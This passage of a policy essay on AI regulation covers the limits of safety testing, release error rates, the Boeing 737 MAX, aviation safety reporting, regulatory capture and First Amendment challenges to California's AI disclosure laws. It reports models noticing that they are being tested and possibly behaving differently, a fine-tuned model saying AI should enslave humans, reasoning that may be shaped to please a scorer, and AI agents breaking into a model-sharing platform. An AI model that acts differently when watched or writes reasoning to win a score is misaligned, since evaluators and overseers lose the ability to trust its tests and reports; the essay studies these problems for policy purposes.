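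### Why a safety test can mislead an honest developer

A test covers only a sample of what a model might do. Suppose a developer sends its model 1,000 requests for help with a pathogen and the model refuses them all. If one such request in 10,000 would get through, the chance of seeing no failures in the test is

$$(1-0.0001)^{1000} \approx 0.90$$

The developer would therefore miss the weakness nine times out of ten. With 95% confidence, 1,000 clean results rule out only failure rates above about 0.3%. If users sent a million such requests, a rate of 0.3% would mean 3,000 dangerous answers. The real rate could be higher, because this calculation assumes that the test requests resemble those that real attackers would send, and attackers look for unusual requests that nobody tested.

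More tests would reduce this problem, but not if the model behaves differently when it is being tested. Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 describes preliminary tests by Apollo Research, an outside group that looks for deceptive behavior. Apollo saw no flagrant misbehavior, but the model often remarked that it seemed to be in a test. Apollo concluded that it couldn't learn much about the model's real tendencies without substantial further experiments, and it declined to give a formal assessment.

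Earlier evidence suggests that a model's test results can change when it notices it is being tested, although such a model may behave just as well elsewhere. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed internal activity associated with being tested in Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model misbehaved more often in some of the tests. Volkswagen's engineers programmed their cars to recognize an emissions test, but an AI developer could end up with a similar problem without anyone intending it, and could publish the overly favorable results in good faith.

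Training can also change a model in ways that nobody planned. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The examples had nothing to do with ethics or politics, yet the model began telling some users that AI should enslave humans. It gave such answers to about a fifth of a selected set of questions unrelated to code. A developer that checked only the quality of the model's code would have missed this.

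Anthropic found a more practical error in its own training. Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which software scores a model's attempts at a task and the training reinforces whatever scores well. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and safety staff read it for signs of trouble. Developers try to keep this reasoning out of the scoring, because otherwise the model may learn to write reasoning that scores well instead of reasoning that reflects what it is doing.

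When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it disclosed that a technical error had given the scoring software access to the model's reasoning in about 8% of these training episodes. The error had also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and another model it had already released. Anthropic said it was unsure how much difference this had made.

Anthropic deserves credit for reporting the error, which outsiders would have struggled to find. But it had published the Opus 4.6 system card two months earlier, apparently without knowing that a fault in training might have made some of the card's evidence less reliable. In February, an auditor who compared the card with the company's internal documents would probably have found that they agreed.

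### Forty releases a year

Even a low error rate adds up over many releases. Suppose frontier developers together release 40 new or updated models a year, and each release has a 2% chance of containing a serious error that nobody has detected. If the errors are independent, which means that one release's error makes another's neither more nor less likely, the chance of at least one in a year is

$$1-(1-0.02)^{40} \approx 55\%$$

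Halving the error rate to 1% lowers this to 33%.

| Chance of a serious undetected error per release | At least one in a year (40 releases) | At least one in five years (200 releases) |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 55% | 98% |
| 1% | 33% | 87% |
| 0.13% | 5% | 23% |

The 2% is made up, because nobody knows the true rate. But the calculation shows that a regulator could cut errors in half, which most safety programs would consider a great success, and the public would still see a serious failure about every third year. Such a failure would not prove that regulation was useless. Reducing the yearly risk to 5% would require an error rate of about 1 in 780, which a developer couldn't confirm without a far longer record than any developer has.

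The assumption of independence is probably false. Developers reuse their training software from one model to the next, which is how Anthropic's error affected at least three of its models, and competitors often rely on the same public tests. To take an extreme case, suppose there is a 2% chance that one shared flaw affects all 40 releases and otherwise there are no errors. The chance of at least one error then falls from 55% to 2%, but the average number of faulty releases stays at 0.8 a year. Maas recommends using a variety of AI designs partly because a single flaw is then less likely to affect them all.

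Most serious errors won't cause a disaster. Perrow cites a U.S. government count of 17 chemical releases in 20 years that had the catastrophic potential of Bhopal. None killed thousands of people, because the wind was blowing the right way, few people lived nearby, or some other condition for a disaster was missing. A company can therefore make a dangerous mistake repeatedly without learning that it is dangerous.

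### The Boeing 737 MAX

In October 2018 a nearly new Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, and in March 2019 another crashed in Ethiopia, killing 346 people in total. In each crash, a false reading from a single sensor indicated that the plane's nose was too high, and software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down until the pilots lost control.

Boeing had added MCAS because the plane's large engines changed how it handled. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees. Boeing had more engineers and knew the aircraft best, and governments rely on AI developers for the same reason. But the employees acting for the FAA still worked for a company that wanted the plane approved quickly.

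Some of what went wrong at Boeing was honest error. Its safety analysis assumed, as federal guidance allowed, that pilots would recognize and correct an MCAS misfire within seconds. In the real emergencies, several alarms went off at once and the crews didn't work out what was happening in time. A congressional investigation later found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012 and had judged the result catastrophic. Boeing had evidence that its assumption was unsafe but did not act on it.

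Boeing also made MCAS more powerful late in development and allowed it to operate at low speeds. The FAA officials who decided what training pilots needed did not know this. In November 2016 Boeing's chief technical pilot for the MAX noticed the change in a simulator and realized that what he had sincerely told the FAA was false. He wrote to a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)".

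In a 2021 agreement with federal prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about the MCAS software. As a result, the FAA's report on pilot training and the manuals airlines gave their pilots both omitted it. Boeing had a strong incentive to keep training requirements light because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if pilots needed simulator sessions. Under the agreement, Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, most of it in compensation. A jury acquitted the chief technical pilot of fraud in 2022, and no individual was convicted over the deception.

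A second fault on the MAX followed a similar course. A cockpit alert was supposed to tell pilots when the plane's two nose-angle sensors disagreed, but a software mistake made it work only on planes with an optional extra. Boeing discovered this in 2017, decided it didn't affect safety, and planned to fix it in a later update, but did not tell the FAA until after the first crash.

The MAX case suggests that an accidental failure can become a deliberate one. An honest mistake can make a company's public statement false, and correcting the statement may mean missing a deadline or losing a contract. If staff keep quiet, the failure becomes deliberate. Their silence also makes the original mistake harder to catch, since FAA officials who knew how powerful MCAS had become might have questioned Boeing's assumptions about pilots. Volkswagen's engineers, by contrast, intended to cheat from the start.

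An AI developer that found an error like Anthropic's could face the same choice just before a release. Legislators could make honesty easier by giving developers a fixed period to correct a published safety claim after learning it is false. Developers would then face a penalty for hiding the mistake, but perhaps not for making it.

### What compliance can certify

The FAA certified the 737 MAX in 2017, and after the crashes both the agency and Boeing said the plane had met the rules. Congressional investigators took this as evidence that the rules were flawed. A certificate of compliance usually means that a company followed a required process, but airline passengers or users of an AI model may think it means the product is safe.

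| Requirement | What an inspector can certify | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Run the promised tests | The company ran them and reported the results accurately | Whether the tests measure the real danger |
| Follow the safety framework | Staff made the release decision as the framework requires | Whether the decision was right |
| Pass an independent audit | The company's claims match its records | Whether the records contain the same mistake |
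| Report incidents | The company reported the incidents it noticed | What it failed to notice |

Inspectors can't yet measure catastrophic risk from AI the way they can measure smoke from a chimney. Dobbe (2022) notes in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* that there is no consensus on how to diagnose and eliminate the new hazards that AI systems create. A developer that follows the best available practice may therefore be using one that doesn't work.

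Inspectors make honest mistakes too. Perrow describes a Union Carbide chemical plant in West Virginia, owned by the same company responsible for the Bhopal plant. Federal inspectors declared it very safe shortly before a gas leak sent about 100 people to hospitals. After the leak, they returned, called the plant an accident waiting to happen, and fined the company. Either the inspectors missed obvious dangers the first time, or the dangers seemed obvious only in hindsight. An investigator who arrives after a disaster will find it hard to tell which.

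Certifying a process is still worthwhile because a developer that runs its tests properly will catch more errors than one that doesn't, and accurate records help investigators trace the errors that get through. But legislators should also plan for errors that nobody catches. Dulac and colleagues point out that a shipbuilder doesn't have to predict every cause of sinking to provide lifeboats. For AI, the equivalents include releasing a model to a small group first, limiting what its agents can reach, and keeping the previous version ready to restore. OpenAI could withdraw the update that made its model flatter users within days because it ran the model on its own computers. A developer that has published a model's weights can't do the same, because other people will have copies.

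## Can regulation reduce honesty or competition?

Rules that miss some lies and mistakes can still do more good than harm. A more serious objection is that regulation reduces honesty, because companies learn to avoid bad news, or reduces competition, because only the largest companies can afford to comply. Critics of AI laws also argue that compulsory disclosure violates free speech and that formal compliance makes people feel safer than they are.

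### When candor becomes evidence

An engineer's memo about a weak safeguard helps a company fix the problem, but it can also help a plaintiff prove that the company knew about it. The four nonprofits that sued the big developers in November 2026 built much of their case on the companies' own warnings. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise a developer to test less, write less down and promise less.

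Suppose an optional safety test costs $1 million and has a 20% chance of finding a flaw, which would let the company avoid $20 million in future losses. The test is worth $4 million on average, so the company runs it. Now suppose finding the flaw would also cost the company $18 million in lawsuits over older models that share it. The average benefit drops to $0.4 million, less than the price of the test, so the company prefers not to know, and it can skip the test without lying to anyone.

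Legislators can require a minimum set of tests, so that a company can't avoid a finding by skipping the test. That doesn't help with tests nobody has thought to require, or with engineers who decide not to put a concern in writing. For those, the law has to make candor less risky. Securities law does this by protecting forward-looking statements that later prove wrong, as Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) note in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*. SB 53's good-faith exemption gives similar protection to developers' statements about catastrophic risk, but it doesn't cover their test results.

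Some of the best evidence on how companies respond to regulation comes from pollution control. The U.S. Environmental Protection Agency reduces penalties for companies that find their own violations, report them promptly and fix them. *Coerced Confessions* (2008), by Jodi Short and Michael Toffel, found that facilities were more likely to report themselves if they had immunity from prosecution for what they disclosed, or if they had recently faced enforcement. The study can't show how many violations companies kept secret, but it suggests that protecting companies that report works best when they also face a real threat of getting caught.

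### Protected reporting in aviation

In December 1974 a TWA jet approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's pilots.

The FAA set up a program to collect such reports, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licenses. In 1976 NASA, which can't punish pilots, took over. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System accepts reports from anyone involved in aviation. NASA removes names and other identifying details before adding a report to its public database, and sends the reporter a receipt.

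FAA rules forbid the agency to use a report to punish the person who filed it, unless it concerns an accident or a crime. The FAA can still learn about a violation from another source and put it on the person's record. But it waives the fine or suspension if the reporter meets four conditions:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that the person was unqualified.
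- The FAA had not found the person in violation during the previous five years.
- The person sent the report within ten days of the violation or of learning about it.

The system receives roughly 100,000 reports in a typical year. They reveal hazards that no crash has exposed yet, but they can't show how common a hazard is, because people choose whether to report.

The National Transportation Safety Board offers a different kind of protection. It investigates crashes and recommends changes but can't punish anyone. Plaintiffs can't use its conclusions as evidence in a suit for damages, though they can use the underlying facts. An aircraft maker's engineers may take part in the investigation, but its lawyers may not.

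Copying these systems for AI would be difficult because there are so few frontier developers. Any of thousands of pilots could have filed a report about a cockpit error, but a report about agents that broke into a platform for sharing AI models would identify the company at once, and colleagues could probably guess who wrote it. Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies anonymize and combine their reports, so that none suffers for uncovering a problem. But vague reports are less useful. Anthropic, for example, searched its own test logs because OpenAI had described a particular breach. Reports about AI therefore need legal protection that doesn't depend on anonymity.

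The waiver would also have to cover companies, since AI engineers have no licenses to lose. That makes the waiver more valuable and easier to abuse. Under a separate program, the FAA forgives airlines for violations they promptly disclose and correct. In March 2007 Southwest Airlines used that program to report that it had missed required inspections for cracks on 46 planes. Southwest then kept flying them, with the approval of an FAA supervisor who was close to the airline's staff. The planes made 1,451 flights after Southwest discovered the problem, and six of them turned out to have cracks. Two FAA inspectors exposed the arrangement, and Southwest later agreed to pay $7.5 million.

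A sensible waiver for AI developers would protect a company's report but not the logs behind it, and would end if the company let the problem continue. If the waiver excluded accidents, as NASA's system does, OpenAI would have gotten no protection for the Hugging Face breach. It might have gotten some protection for reporting the irregular activity it detected in May, when a warning would have been most useful.

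### Rules that protect large companies

Southwest's friendly supervisor is an example of regulatory capture, in which an agency serves the industry it is supposed to police. The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries usually acquire regulation for themselves and that it is "designed and operated primarily for" their benefit.

Stigler's explanation is that small groups with a lot at stake organize better than large groups with little at stake. Suppose a rule costs each of 10 million customers $10 and earns each of ten companies $10 million. Every company has a reason to hire lobbyists, while hardly any customer has a reason to learn that the rule exists. He thought industries especially wanted the government to keep out new competitors. He pointed out that the board regulating American airlines had not admitted a new major carrier since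 its creation in 1938. He also found that in the early 1930s, states tended to set stricter weight limits for trucks where trucks competed most directly with railroads.

OpenAI's campaign over SB 53 seems to support Stigler. In 2025, when it opposed the law, OpenAI warned Governor Newsom in a public letter about compliance costs: "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot." In August 2026, a month after it admitted its role in the Hugging Face breach, it asked California for the stricter monitoring rules described earlier. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that OpenAI also wanted stronger cybersecurity requirements. The company said its own new safeguards had taken "substantial engineering work" and delayed its research. Since OpenAI has already added these safeguards, it would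 gain if its competitors had to add them too.

Darren Kimura, who runs AI Squared, a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such rules would burden smaller developers and could create a "moat" around established ones. He also said the protections might be necessary despite this. His warning about the moat is the more credible of the two claims, because stricter rules would probably bring his company customers.

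Whether the rule is good matters more than OpenAI's motives for wanting it. A developer in a race can sincerely want a rule that binds everyone, and outsiders need protection from escaped agents no matter who asks for it. Asking which companies would have to pay is more useful than asking about motives.

Europe's General Data Protection Regulation shows that a law covering companies of nearly every size can make a market more concentrated. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg studied more than 27,000 websites around the time the privacy law took effect in May 2018. Within a week, sites had cut their use of outside technology vendors by 15% for European visitors. They were more likely to drop small vendors, so the vendor market became 17% more concentrated. Most of the change faded by the end of the year, but it lasted among advertising vendors, which regulators watched most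 closely.

Compliance burdens small companies more than large ones because many of its costs don't shrink with the company. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (Marino and Lane, 2026) cites an estimate that complying with the EU AI Act could cost up to €400,000 for some types of AI system. That would be 20% of annual revenue for a company that takes in €2 million, but 0.08% for one that takes in €500 million.

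A revenue threshold is the obvious way to limit the burden on startups. Guha and colleagues point out that American securities law also has lighter requirements for smaller companies. If California applied OpenAI's proposal only to developers above SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold, the proposal would have little effect on startups. Kimura's objection would be stronger if the state later extended the duties to all developers.

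A company with little revenue can still train a dangerous model if investors give it enough money, which is why the FRONTIER Act also counts spending. In a policy brief, *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023), Guha, Lawrence and colleagues warn that a developer could get around a threshold based on computing power by training several models below it and combining their outputs. If duties increased in steps, based on both spending and revenue, developers would gain less by staying just under a threshold.

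Industry opposition helped remove audits from SB 53 and shrink its penalties before it passed. This looks more like capture that weakens rules than the kind OpenAI's critics fear, in which rules keep competitors out. So far, developers have gained more from the first kind.

### Free speech and trade secrets

Companies can also fight disclosure in court. Under California's AB 2013, developers of generative AI must publish a general summary of their training data, including its sources, its approximate size and whether it contains copyrighted or personal material. Elon Musk's xAI sued in December 2025, three days before the law took effect. According to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025), the company called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime".

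xAI argues that the law forces it to speak, destroys its property by exposing trade secrets, and is too vague. The first argument poses the greatest danger to other laws. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* explains that a broad free-speech ruling could undermine SB 53 and its counterparts in New York and Illinois.

Much depends on which test the judges apply. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe three:

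| Test | When it applies | What the state must show | Usual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | By default, when a law dictates what someone must say | The law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest | The law fails |
| Intermediate scrutiny | Commercial speech, such as advertising | The law directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary | Uncertain |
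| *Zauderer* review, named after a 1985 case | Required commercial disclosures that are factual and uncontroversial | The disclosure is reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome | The law survives |

In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block AB 2013 while the case continued. He wrote that xAI had relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals", according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). But he applied intermediate scrutiny instead of the most lenient test, and he saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win on free-speech grounds.

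xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, and on November 18 it asked the judges to overturn Bernal's decision. They had not published a ruling by November 28, according to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026), so the law remains in force. In a brief supporting it, the privacy group S.T.O.P. (2026) and its allies argue that xAI has already complied without apparent harm to its business.

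On November 9, a divided Ninth Circuit panel issued a preliminary ruling on two California climate laws. The judges did not consider AI, but the ruling may indicate how the court would treat AI safety laws. They let the state require companies to report emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy. They found that the state probably could not require reports on emissions by suppliers and customers, or on the financial risks a company faces from climate change. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that the court distinguished facts about past emissions from predictions and value judgments on a politically contested subject.

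If courts apply the same distinction to SB 53, its duties to report incidents and test results should be fairly safe from legal challenge. The duty to provide a summary of a catastrophic risk assessment is more vulnerable because the summary includes predictions about events that may never happen. California could reply that SB 53 lets developers choose their methods, and that the predictions concern products the developers sell.

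The state would also need better evidence. According to WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026), the judges credited studies showing that mandatory reporting had cut emissions by about 7% to 8%. California has no comparable figure for AI safety reports. The court rejected the state's claim that it was preventing deception, because the state hadn't shown that companies routinely misled people about climate change. The disputes and incidents of 2026 would give lawmakers a stronger record on AI.

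Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to require developers to disclose facts rather than judgments. Facts are also easier for an auditor to check. But this approach would leave out some useful information. OpenAI's test results for loss of control are facts, but readers most wanted to know the risk tier, a judgment that OpenAI never published.

Even a broad victory for xAI would probably leave SB 53's ban on false statements mostly intact, since the First Amendment doesn't protect misleading commercial speech. The trade-secret argument is also weaker against SB 53, which lets developers redact what they publish.

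### False assurance

Newsom warned of "a false sense of security" in his 2024 veto of SB 1047 because he thought the bill covered the wrong models. Guha and colleagues worry more about whether a government can carry out the rules it adopts, even if those rules cover the right models. One of those colleagues, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, helped lead the expert group that Newsom appointed after the veto.

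They argue that disclosure works when people can understand the information, act on it and verify it. Food labels look official, but shoppers often can't verify them. American regulators stopped randomly sampling products, and in 1994 a government watchdog concluded that the accuracy of about 500,000 nutrition labels would depend largely on the food industry.

The federal government has struggled to disclose even its own use of AI. A 2020 executive order required agencies to publish lists of their AI systems, but at most half of the agencies that demonstrably used AI published one. Large agencies did better than small ones, but Customs and Border Protection left its facial recognition system off the list until researchers noticed the omission.

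Government hiring is a large part of the problem. Guha and colleagues reported in a 2023 brief that fewer than 1% of new AI PhDs took government jobs. Disclosure can also make behavior worse. The brief cites studies in which advisers who revealed a conflict of interest went on to give more biased advice, and the people they advised felt less comfortable rejecting it. An AI developer that had published a frank list of risks might also feel freer to take them.

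Extending the law to smaller models would answer Newsom's objection, but it would worsen the other problem by giving an understaffed agency many more companies to check. There are only about five frontier developers, so a small team could get to know each of them well. A narrow law with enough inspectors is less likely to mislead the public than a broad one with too few, provided officials say plainly which models the narrow law does not cover.

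Guha and colleagues still recommend some government oversight, including reporting of harmful incidents, which takes relatively little expertise to set up, and private audits under government supervision. SB 53 includes a narrow form of incident reporting but no such audits.

### Starting with cooperation

Regulators have reason to be gentle so that companies stay candid, but also to be tough so that companies don't capture them. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite argue that regulators should start by cooperating, impose harsher penalties on companies that abuse their trust, and become lenient again when a company reforms. Punishing everyone from the start makes well-meaning companies defensive, while relying only on persuasion lets dishonest ones take advantage.

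Ayres and Braithwaite picture the penalties as a pyramid. Most cases end at the wide base, with persuasion, because companies know that harsher steps are available. California can take only some of these steps against an AI developer:

| Step in the pyramid | What California can do |
|---|---|
| Persuasion, then a warning | Officials can do both informally |
| Civil penalty | Up to $1 million per violation of SB 53 |
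| Criminal penalty | None under SB 53; prosecutors would need another law, such as one against fraud |
| Suspending or revoking a license | Developers have no license to lose; the state can ask a judge for an injunction |

Frontier AI suits this approach in one respect, because the same few companies release models several times a year and a regulator could learn which of them deserve trust. But familiarity also makes it easier for companies to capture the regulator. Ayres and Braithwaite therefore want public-interest groups to see the information regulators see, take part in negotiations and have the right to sue. The Midas Project already plays part of this role for AI, but it can see only public documents.

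Responsive regulation depends on telling mistakes from lies. Suppose a developer gains $50 million if it successfully conceals bad test results, has a 50% chance of getting caught, and loses $200 million if the regulator punishes it. Its expected gain is $25 million and its expected loss is $100 million, so it loses money on average by lying. If the regulator forgives mistakes, and a developer caught lying can pass the lie off as a mistake 80% of the time, the expected loss falls to $20 million and lying becomes profitable on average. A regulator that punishes every mistake avoids this problem but gives honest companies a reason to hide their mistakes.

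Investigators can rarely prove what someone was thinking, but they can see what the company did after it learned the truth. A developer deserves leniency if it promptly reports an error, preserves the logs and corrects its public statement, but not if it waits until a journalist calls, deletes records or repeats the supposed mistake with its next model. By this standard, Boeing would not have deserved leniency over its 737 MAX, even though some of its first errors were honest.
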